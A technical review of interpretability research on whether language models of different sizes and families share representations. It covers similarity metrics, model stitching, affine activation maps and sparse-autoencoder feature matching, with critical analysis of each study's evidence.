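Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other has a weight of 0.5. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 1% reduces the weight to 0.37. Scores were lower at stricter tolerances and rose less with capability, both for neighbours and for the tree.

The models increasingly agree on which inputs belong together, but much less on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised theory implies agreement on distances too. This matters for transfer because a rotation preserves every distance. If two models share only their neighbours, a rotation cannot map one model's representations onto the other's, although a map that stretches some directions might.

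*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the neighbour result too. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are about the closest 1%, and many of them are only loosely related to it. Two models can share these neighbours because the collection contains no closer matches. With 15 million pictures, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but amounts to fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection at every size instead, the overlap stayed stable.

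The trend towards more agreement with vision models in better language models followed the same pattern. Among a million pictures, it disappeared when only the ten nearest neighbours were compared and returned when the nearest 1% were. Better language models therefore agree more with vision models about broad categories, but not about fine distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in total. When they measured capability by four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

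Koepke and colleagues tested whether longer captions would close the gap between vision and language models. They had a model describe a set of photographs in up to 500 words, then compared how vision models ranked all the distances between the photographs with how language models ranked the distances between the descriptions. Agreement improved with length but levelled off between 100 and 250 words, reaching 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. The same comparison using CKA gave 83% to 92%, because CKA depends mostly on a few large components that both kinds of model share. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this misalignment to the data, which would mean that larger models won't fix it.

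### A partial defence

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) come closest to defending the trend in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They think poor captions hid it. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, alignment correlated only moderately with MMLU scores (r = 0.46). The correlation was 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Calibration made no difference. Alignment also correlated with scores on a science test (r = 0.73), but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with what a picture shows.

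This answers only some of the criticism. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, a coarse setting in which Koepke and colleagues also find a trend. Their 21 models include several old and weak ones, so the correlation could be positive even if the newest models had stopped improving. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, says in an article reposted by the blog (Roughly) Daily that half the community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong, and that his group was happy with that response.

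Comparing vision models with language models is a much harder test than transfer between model sizes requires. Two language models process the same text, and their representations agree far more. In the million- and 15-million-item collections where the vision–language overlap collapsed, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, such as OpenLlama models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. In six language models from several families, the distances between descriptions of similar objects had almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These figures show that language models are already alike in many respects, but not that they become more alike as they grow. Most of the evidence for that trend involves vision models.

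Transfer also doesn't depend on the philosophical part of the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the fact that models converge. But a researcher who wants to reuse a steering vector only needs the models' representations to be alike, whether that similarity comes from representing the world accurately or from training on the same websites.

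### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang directly compared 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 800 problems, drawn equally from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag. For each problem, they recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt and whether the model then answered correctly. They used the 14 smaller models for the main analysis and the two largest to check whether the results held for larger models.

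If models become alike because they learn the truth about the world, they should be most alike on the problems they can solve. Usama and Chang found the opposite. On the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, the average CKA between models was 0.897. On the 224 that at least ten solved, it was 0.830. Adding the two largest models gave almost the same result, 0.901 against 0.839. In a separate test of four models without instruction tuning, the difference was larger: 0.962 on the problems that none of them solved, against 0.827 on those that all four solved. Among the 14 models, the difference varied a lot between benchmarks:

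| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |

In mathematics, the models were more alike where they succeeded. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that get the answer right have to work in similar ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

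The CKA values are hard to interpret with so few problems. By the formula in the previous section, pure noise with the widths of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of the sampled models, would score about 0.93 on either set. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it could still be high and could differ between hard and easy problems. Neighbour overlap is better evidence because its chance level is at most 0.05 here. It was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584 on the easy ones.

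To explain this, Usama and Chang propose that models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt when a problem is hard, so each model ends up with a similar, unspecific average of the prompt. In six models, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48. But their measure of diffuseness, entropy, can also rise just because a prompt is longer, and they did not test the explanation by intervening on attention.

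Usama and Chang also found that the models were less alike in later layers. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They call this a "generation gap" and describe it as a difference between reading the input and producing the output. However, all the activations come from the last token of the prompt, so the experiment compares earlier layers with later ones and does not measure the models while they generate text. The drop also fits poorly with another of their analyses, which gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so its size may depend heavily on how they divided and paired the layers.

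The third finding, the probe result from the first section, is that models share information about whether they will answer correctly but hardly use it. Removing that information changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. The lower figure rests on very few problems, because only five of the 800 were solved by all 14 models, and the higher one comes from the 224 easy problems. Switching off single attention heads changed up to 63% of a model's answers, but this shows only that some heads matter in general, not that they carry information about correctness.

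Even a precise result of this kind would provide little evidence about shared features in general. A probe for correctness may only detect that a question is difficult, and a model does not need to represent difficulty to answer the question. Models could share and use the features that determine which answer they give, and this experiment would not have detected those features.

### Do findings about inputs transfer better than findings about reasoning?

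Usama and Chang conclude that discoveries about how models process their input should generalise across architectures, while discoveries about reasoning in late layers are unlikely to. They infer this from the CKA scores and did not test a circuit or steering vector from one model in another.

High CKA in the early layers is weak evidence for the first half of the claim, because their untrained models had a higher average CKA than the trained ones, and an untrained model has no learned circuits to share. Low CKA in the late layers is also weak evidence for the second half, because two models can contain the same feature and still have low CKA if one of them also has a large component of its own. Late layers prepare the prediction of the next token, and models with different vocabularies may need different large components for that even if they reached the answer in the same way.

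Early and late layers are also poor proxies for input and reasoning. A model that works through a problem in writing spreads its reasoning over many tokens, and each token passes through both the early and late layers. And successful models were most alike on GSM8K, the benchmark that requires the most explicit step-by-step reasoning.

Still, other studies support a milder version of the claim. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on different datasets had similar early layers but different late ones. Herbst and colleagues compared a language model with a text-embedding model and found overlaps of around 0.5 across many early and middle layers, while the final layers were never the most similar. Transfer is therefore probably harder near the output, but establishing a strict boundary between input processing and reasoning would require evidence from interventions.

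### What a score says about a single direction

All these measures average over many directions, and a few can dominate the result. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of two image classifiers shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions out of 64, one for each class of image. Herbst and colleagues could reduce the representations of language models, which were 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions wide, to about 100 dimensions and keep most of their alignment with vision models. The overall score would be the same whether a refusal direction lay inside such a shared subspace or almost entirely outside it.

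We can calculate how much an average guarantees. Suppose we use linear regression to predict model X's activations from model Y's, and it explains a share R² of the total variance. This R² is an average over X's principal components, weighted by their variance. If one component has a share s of the variance, then the regression must explain at least

1 − (1 − R²)/s

of that component. With an overall R² of 0.95, a component that makes up 20% of the variance must be at least 75% predictable. For a component with 1% of the variance the formula gives −4, which guarantees nothing. Model Y might not represent it at all.

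A low score is just as uninformative about a particular direction, since the one we care about may be among the few that the models share. But the same regression can test a direction φ by itself. Xφ is the list of readouts along φ, one for each input, and the share of its variance that Y can predict is

R²(φ) = ‖QyᵀXφ‖² / ‖Xφ‖²

where Xφ is centred and Qy is, as before, an orthonormal basis for the span of Y's columns. The test needs inputs on which the feature varies, and separate inputs for fitting and for testing, or a wide model will appear to predict anything. A high value means that a linear probe can read the feature from Y. It does not mean that Y uses the feature, or that adding a vector to Y's activations would have the same effect as adding φ to X's. To find that out, we need a map that says which vector to add.

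## Can one model's activations be translated into another's?

Within a family of language models, an affine map can translate activations well enough for one model to continue from another's internal state, but the translation always loses something. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the largest pair tested, translating from the small model to the large one lost far more than translating in the opposite direction.

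### How to fit a map

Researchers fit the map by regression:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the residual stream at one layer of each. For Gemma 2, Chen and colleagues used 180,000 web texts of up to 128 tokens, which gives at most 23 million pairs of states.
2. Pair each token in one model with a token in the other.
3. Choose which layer of the source to map to which layer of the target.
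4. Solve for the matrix P and offset b that best predict the target's states from the source's.
5. Measure the error on text that played no part in the fit.

Pairing tokens is trivial if the models share a tokenizer. If they don't, the token boundaries differ. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair each target token with the first source token that ends at the same character or later. If the target splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and the source splits it into "unbeliev" and "able", the rule pairs "un" with "unbeliev". The source's state then reflects six letters that the target has not processed yet.

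For step 4, let X and Y hold the centred states of the source and target, with one row per token. Ridge regression gives

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY and b = ȳ − x̄P

where x̄ and ȳ are the mean states and I is the identity matrix. A source state h then becomes hP + b. The small constant λ stops the weights from becoming huge along directions in which the source barely varies. Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues minimise a similar error by gradient descent instead.

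The matrix P that maps Gemma-2-2B activations to Gemma-2-9B activations has 2,304 × 3,584 entries, or about 8.3 million. A few million tokens are still plenty to fit it, because each of the 3,584 output coordinates is a separate regression with 2,304 weights.

When the source model's activations don't fully determine the target's, the best prediction is the average of the target activations consistent with them. Translated activations therefore vary less than the target's own. If the source explains 30% of the variance along some direction, the translated activations have only 30% of the target's variance along it.

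Translating a steering vector requires only P, because the offset cancels when we subtract one translated mean state from the other. Chen and colleagues therefore omit the offset. Bello and colleagues' published formula includes it, which would shift every translated vector by the same amount, whatever the concept.

To use a small model's probe on a large model, the researcher maps the large model's activations into the small model's space and applies the probe there. This requires a second map, from large to small.

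### Stitching

A low error on held-out text doesn't guarantee that the translated states will work in the target model, because the error may lie in the directions that the target's later layers depend on. Model stitching tests this by running the source model's first layers, translating their output, and running the target's remaining layers on the result.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the stitching layer in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, a study of image classifiers. They also encountered what later became the main dispute about the method. In a related experiment, they fitted maps that compensate for turning an image upside down. From the third convolutional layer on, maps trained to classify images correctly did so more often than maps trained to reproduce the original activations, though they reproduced those activations less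 accurately.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a measure of similarity. They freeze both networks, train only the stitch, and compute

penalty = error of the best stitched network − error of the target network

A penalty of zero or less means the source's early layers work at least as well in the target as the target's own. The stitch must be simple, usually affine, or it could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

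Stitching the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another trained from a different random seed raised error by at most three percentage points. When one classifier was trained with labels and the other without them, the increase was at most five points. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. CKA can't show such an improvement because it is symmetric and measures only how far apart two representations are. Useless coordinates can also lower CKA without making the stitched network less accurate.

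### When a stitch succeeds for the wrong reason

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) raised an early doubt in *Model Stitching*. They expected each layer to stitch accurately to only a few nearby layers of the other network, but stitches between distant layers also reached high accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, traced the problem to how researchers train the stitch. Task-loss matching trains it to make the combined network give correct answers, while direct matching trains it to reproduce the target's own activations, as the regression above does. They tested both methods by stitching layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Task-loss matching gave this result for only 64% of layers in one type of image classifier and 24% in vision transformers, while direct matching gave it for 100% in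 both. They attribute the failures to task-loss matching producing activations unlike any the target normally has, which happen to trigger the right answers.

Direct matching also found the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed more often (66% of the time against 35% in the first type of classifier), but both methods mostly failed in vision transformers (12% and 10%).

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reports striking counterexamples. One network recognised greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy, and another named the colour of a plain patch. The team assigned a colour to each digit and trained a stitch from the colour network into the digit network, using only the patches. The combined network output the assigned digit with 100% accuracy, although no image contained a digit. Stitching still worked when the team replaced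 the colour network with ten clusters of random noise.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the stitch only has to move each cluster to a place that the target model classifies as the right digit. An affine map can send ten points in a high-dimensional space to any ten places, unless the points are linearly related.

Next-token prediction is much harder to fake, since a stitch has to preserve distinctions between tens of thousands of possible tokens in many different contexts. Chen and colleagues also use direct matching, but this doesn't completely remove the problem. If every "7" in the data has a green background, a regression can predict much of a shape network's state from a colour network's state, and held-out images with the same correlation won't reveal the mistake.

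Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the image produces nearly the same state in the source network as a real photograph does. If the target network relies on the same cues, it should also respond similarly to both images. They train the stitch on the synthetic images, with the target's own responses as the goal, and test it on real ones. Under this test, networks that relied on different cues no longer looked as similar. The experiments used small image classifiers, and the method would be harder to apply to text because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

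### Stitching language models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues fitted two maps for each pair of models, one from the small model up to the large one and one back down. If s and t are the two models' states on the same token, the training loss is

‖up(s) − t‖² + ‖down(t) − s‖² + α‖down(up(s)) − s‖² + α‖up(down(t)) − t‖²

The first two terms are for direct matching in each direction. The last two are an inversion penalty, which encourages each map to undo the other. The researchers tried several values of α and chose 1.

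They then measured how well the stitched models predicted the next token of unseen web text. The score is the average negative log probability that a model assigned to the correct token, so lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
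| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The GPT-2 result is the most encouraging. The first half of GPT-2 small, followed by the later layers of GPT-2 medium, predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the combination, as we would expect if the map preserved everything the small model had computed.

In the other two pairs, this limit does not explain the whole drop in performance. The first three quarters of Gemma-2-2B followed by the last fifth of Gemma-2-9B had a loss of 3.28, much worse than Gemma-2-2B alone at 2.52. The loss was 0.92 higher than that of Gemma-2-9B alone, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5. In the opposite direction, from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B, that probability fell by a factor of only 1.2 compared with Gemma-2-2B alone.

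These scores don't measure how much of the success depends on abstract features. A state in the residual stream also contains information about the current token, and a map that preserved only that information would still allow some prediction. Chen and colleagues' table has no control for this, such as Bansal and colleagues' untrained network. The table does show that the target's later layers can use translated states, which no similarity score could establish.

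### The limit on maps from a narrower model

The matrix that translates Gemma-2-2B's activations into Gemma-2-9B's has 2,304 rows, so its rank is at most 2,304. However well we fit it, the translated activations can vary along at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions. Along the other 1,280, they have a constant value set by the offset, and a translated steering vector has no component. Chen and colleagues note that an SAE translated with the same matrix has the same limit.

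On average, 64% (2,304/3,584) of the squared length of a random direction in Gemma-2-9B lies in the subspace that the map can reach. The best vector the map could produce would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.80 with that direction. A real feature could lie entirely inside this subspace or mostly outside it.

Passing Gemma-2-9B's states through 2,304 dimensions and back gives a loss of 2.66, which is 0.30 above normal (last column of the table). Translating from Gemma-2-2B raises the loss by 0.92, so the narrow space explains perhaps a third of that increase. The rest may arise because the small model didn't compute some of what the large one needs, or because its states contain the information in a form that an affine map can't extract. Mapping from the large model to the small one also raises the loss, by 0.21, although the rank limit doesn't apply in that direction.

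Mapping activations from the small model to the large one and back barely raises the loss, which is 2.53 for Gemma, but this is little evidence that the models share features. The small model's 2,304 dimensions fit easily within the large model's 3,584, and the inversion penalty trains the maps to recover the original activations.

### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues offer a theory of why affine maps should work at all. Their hypothesis is that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, then there are a layer in each, a matrix A and an offset p such that

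h_T(x) ≈ A h_S(x) + p

for every text x from a similar distribution. Here h_S and h_T are the states of the source and target, now written as columns.

The derivation assumes a universal set of n features, each with a direction in a shared space of D dimensions, where D is larger than either model's width. Let W be the n × D matrix of these directions and c(x) the list of how strongly text x activates each feature. The text's position in the shared space is u = Wᵀc(x). Each model has only a compressed version of this position:

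h_S = P_Sᵀu + b_S

h_T = P_Tᵀu + b_T

To translate, we undo the first compression and apply the second:

A = P_Tᵀ(P_Sᵀ)† and p = b_T − A b_S

The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

The trouble is that nothing can fully undo a projection to a smaller space. Multiplying P_Sᵀu by (P_Sᵀ)† does not return u. It returns only the part of u that the source kept. If Π is the projection onto that part, the translated state differs from the true one by

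P_Tᵀ(I − Π)u

Suppose the shared space has four coordinates, for French, politeness, legal language and computer code. The small model keeps the first two and the large model keeps the first three. A French legal text at (2, 1, 3, 0) has the state (2, 1) in the small model. The pseudoinverse maps this back to (2, 1, 0, 0) in the shared space, which becomes (2, 1, 0) in the large model. The large model's own state for the text is (2, 1, 3), so the translation preserves French and politeness exactly but loses legal language.

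The equation is therefore inexact for anything the large model keeps but the small model discards. Bello and colleagues allow for some mismatch by writing ≈, but we need to know how large the mismatch is. If large models are useful because they represent features that small ones don't, the hypothesis fails for the features that make them useful.

A fitted map can have a lower average error than the formula because it relies on correlations in the sample. If most of the legal texts in the sample are also polite, regression will predict some legal language from politeness, as in the coloured-digit problem. This reduces the error, but the translated politeness vector then also makes the large model use legal language.

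A linear map can also fail even when the information is present. When only a few features are active at a time, as in superposition, a nonlinear method can sometimes identify them from a compressed state.

The derivation also assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength on every text. This may not hold if, for example, a large model detects sarcasm that a small one does not, although both have a direction for it.

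As evidence for the shared space, Bello and colleagues used least squares to predict the 16,384 directions in Gemma-2-2B's SAE dictionary from the 16,384 in Gemma-2-9B's. The error had a Frobenius norm of about 114. They call this small because it is spread over 38 million entries and because random matrices gave a much larger error.

However, 114 is about what we should expect if the dictionaries were unrelated. If each direction has length 1, a common convention for SAEs, then the whole dictionary has a norm of √16,384 = 128. A regression on 3,584 unrelated columns removes a fraction 3,584/16,384 of its square, which leaves

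√(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113

Random matrices with larger entries would give larger errors just because of their scale. The test probably could not have succeeded anyway, because it pairs each entry in one dictionary with the same-numbered entry in the other, and separately trained SAEs list their features in arbitrary order. It also used layer 20 of both models, which is at quite different relative depths. The result is not evidence for or against a shared space, and Chen and colleagues' stitches are a better test.

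### Which layers correspond?

The usual rule is to pair layers at the same relative depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this rule by fitting a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The error was lowest when the two layers were at about the same relative depth.

The experiment tested whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. If they do, parts of the large model should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small one. The diagonal pattern suggests instead that the large model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps. But the error measure was a share of the state's total length, so the large model could still do something new in the state's smaller components without noticeably changing the pattern.

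Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and matched it to the layer of the larger model with the highest SVCCA score, rather than assuming that matching layers sit at equal relative depth. For Gemma, this matched layer 20 of 26 to layer 33 of 42, which are 77% and 79% of the way through. Relative depths differed more in the pairs of smaller models. Layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small (50%) matched layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium (42%), and layer 3 of 6 in Pythia 70M (50%) matched layer 4 of 12 in Pythia 160M (33%).

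There may not be a single matching layer at all. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, introduced MATCHA, a method that learns which layers correspond while it learns the map. It rebuilds each target layer ℓ from a weighted mixture of all the source layers j:

mixture = Σⱼ αₗⱼ hⱼ

The weights α for each target layer are positive and add up to 1. MATCHA computes them from the source's states, so they can differ between prompts. One matrix, shared by all layers, then maps the mixture into the target's space, and a small nonlinear network corrects the result. MATCHA is therefore more flexible than an affine map.

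Sudakov and colleagues trained it on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from three families. The weights mostly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and the pattern curved away from the diagonal in the middle of the network. When they kept only the most important source layer for each target layer, performance fell sharply. That test is somewhat unfair to single layers, because the map had learned to work with a mixture. A better comparison is a version of MATCHA that they trained with fixed relative-depth pairs from the start:

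| Method | Nearest real state is the correct one (small to large) | Overlap of top five next tokens (small to large) | Small model's probe on a large model | Large model's probe on a small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, relative depth | 0.627 | 0.281 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| MATCHA with fixed relative depth | 0.686 | 0.435 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Full MATCHA | 0.808 | 0.449 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

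The first column gives the share of translated states whose closest real state in the target model came from the same prompt. Learned layer weights raise this share a lot, but they barely change which tokens the translated states predict.

The last two columns show how well a probe detects hallucinated answers to trivia questions. Each number is the probability that the probe ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Learned weights made no clear difference when a small model's probe was applied to a large model (0.658 against 0.654, with a spread of 0.004 to 0.007 between runs). They helped when the probe came from the large model, though all of these scores are modest.

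The poor results for linear regression are weak evidence against affine maps. The training set had only 1,030 conversations, and the method uses one token from each, so there were fewer examples than dimensions in any of the seven models. With so few examples, a separate regression for each pair of layers will overfit badly. MATCHA's shared matrix learns from all the layers at once. Its largest gains were between model families. Relative depth performed closer to MATCHA within a family, which is the usual case when researchers compare model sizes.

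### Maps between final layers

The last layer is a special case, because a linear map should exist there whenever two models make the same predictions. A model computes its scores for the next token as hU, where h is the final state and U is the output head, a matrix with one column per token. If two models share a vocabulary and give the same scores, then h_S U_S = h_T U_T, and so

h_T = h_S U_S U_T†

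This requires no similarity between their earlier layers.

Gorbett and Jana fitted maps from one model's final states to another's and let the target's output head choose each token. On 100 MMLU questions, Gemma 3 270M alone scored 22%, slightly below chance. With states translated from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma's output head scored 68%, close to Qwen's own 70%. Qwen's output head scored 21% with states translated from Gemma. The source model computes the answer and the output head only converts it into tokens, so a small model gains nothing from a large model's head.

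For longer answers, success depended on how often the two tokenizers split text in the same places. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the frequency of matching splits correlated at 0.90 with writing quality. Matching splits matter because the derivation compares scores for the same tokens. Pairs with a smaller source model wrote poorly regardless of the tokenizer.

Gorbett and Jana also tried earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Maps at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth had 0% accuracy. At the last one or two layers, accuracy reached 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that the models share an output space rather than internal reasoning.

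This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. They describe decoding the translated states through the target's output head but don't mention running the layers in between. If they skipped those layers, even Llama's own state from a quarter of the way through might have decoded to nonsense, so the 0% would be weak evidence about the map. They also report that the maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision at every depth, but a regression with about 4,000 weights per output can't fit 1.55 million varied pairs exactly. That figure more likely measures how accurately the computer solved the equations. Chen and colleagues ran the target's remaining layers, and their GPT-2 stitch from the middle of the network worked, so useful translation is possible before the final layers, at least within a model family.

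## Do the features found in a small model also exist in a larger one?

Some do, but nobody knows what share. Researchers look for features in each model separately and then match the two sets. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), can find quite different features when they train it twice on the same model, so a feature that seems to be missing from the large model may still be there.

### Neurons

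Neurons are the simplest candidates because finding them requires no training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they searched the others for the neuron with the most strongly correlated activations over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistently close matches.

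Most of these neurons were easy to describe. Some responded to a particular token, words starting with a certain letter, or a position in the text, and others to syntax or topic. A few had a role inside the network, such as changing how confident the model was in its prediction or turning off an attention head.

The study compared models of the same size, so it doesn't directly test whether neurons recur in a larger one. But if at least 95% of neurons have no close counterpart in a model with the same architecture and training data, we should expect few matches in a larger model. The features may still be present, because in superposition a feature involves many neurons, and two models can distribute it differently.

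Recent work has made neurons look easier to interpret. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if we count positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neither finding implies that a larger model has the same neurons, because functions could be divided differently among the neurons of two models even if every neuron were clear. Clear neurons would, however, let researchers compare model sizes without training an SAE first.

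### Matching two dictionaries

Most studies of shared features use SAEs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released hundreds of them, covering every layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. We call the directions in an SAE's dictionary "entries" because each is only a candidate for a feature the model uses.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched entries between models of different sizes, including Pythia 70M and 160M, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B:

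1. Run both models and their SAEs on the same text (22,500 tokens for Gemma).
2. For each entry in the smaller model's dictionary, find the entry in the larger model's dictionary whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
4. Discard pairs in which several entries chose the same partner.
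5. Put the remaining pairs in the same order in both dictionaries and compare the geometry of their directions.

Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, or some 3,300 in a dictionary of 16,384. This percentage doesn't estimate how many features the models share, because dropping punctuation features removes real matches and picking the best of 16,384 candidates in a small sample creates false ones. The Gemma-2-2B SAE that Chen and colleagues used activates about 77 entries per token. At that rate, the average entry would activate around 100 times in 22,500 tokens, but an entry that activates once in 10,000 tokens would activate only about twice. However, Lan and colleagues repeated the analysis with other texts and sample sizes, and the results did not change drastically.

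The last step was SVCCA, with one row per feature rather than one per input. The score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features.

That looks like strong evidence, but the random scores suggest that SVCCA compared very little of the two dictionaries. Suppose we reduce each set of n directions to a single number per feature. If the two lists of numbers are unrelated, the average size of their correlation is about

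√(2/(πn))

This matches the random scores that Lan and colleagues report for groups of related features in the two Pythia models:

| Concept | Feature pairs | Score, matched | Score, random pairing | √(2/(πn)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
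| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If the method had kept ten dimensions of each dictionary, 24 randomly paired features would have scored above 0.5 by chance. Judging from the baselines, then, the scores probably describe a single dominant direction in each model, out of 512 and 768 dimensions. If so, the 0.70 for Gemma means only that matched features have similar positions along one axis, and we would learn almost nothing from it about the other dimensions.

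Their second measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), does use all the dimensions. It ranks the distances between every two features in one model and checks whether the distances between the matched features in the other model rank similarly. For the same Gemma layers, the rank correlation was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for randomly matched features. We shouldn't expect a very high value, because most directions in a large dictionary are nearly perpendicular. They are therefore about equally far apart, so small errors can easily change the ranking.

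A comparison between Gemma-1-2B and its chat version gives a rough idea of a good score. RSA was 0.25, and about half of the pairs passed the filters. These two models are almost the same, yet the geometry of their matched features agreed only slightly better than between Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The lower share of pairs that passed the filters for the Gemma-2 models is a clearer sign of a difference between the sizes, although it also depends on how well the SAEs work.

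Middle layers matched best, while early layers scored much lower. This doesn't fit well with Usama and Chang's suggestion that findings about how models process their input should generalise best. Lan and colleagues suspect that the early layers contain few meaningful features to compare.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

To interpret a failed match, we need to know how often matches fail when the features are certainly the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, from different random seeds. They then used an algorithm to match the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity.

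Each entry in an SAE has an encoder direction, which detects the feature, and a decoder direction, which adds it to the reconstruction. The decoder direction is the one we have been calling the dictionary direction. Paulo and Belrose matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

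Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared in Pythia 160M, and 30% of the 131,000 entries were shared in Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched entries still had clear meanings. For example, one in Pythia responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

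Training more dictionaries on the same model recovers more of its features, but slowly. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Entries that fired often were more likely to recur, with some exceptions. So failing to find a feature in a single dictionary for the large model is weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially if the feature is rare.

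The disagreement depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active entries per token reduced it. Older SAEs, which penalise total activation, were more stable than newer ones that keep a fixed number of active entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap using older SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

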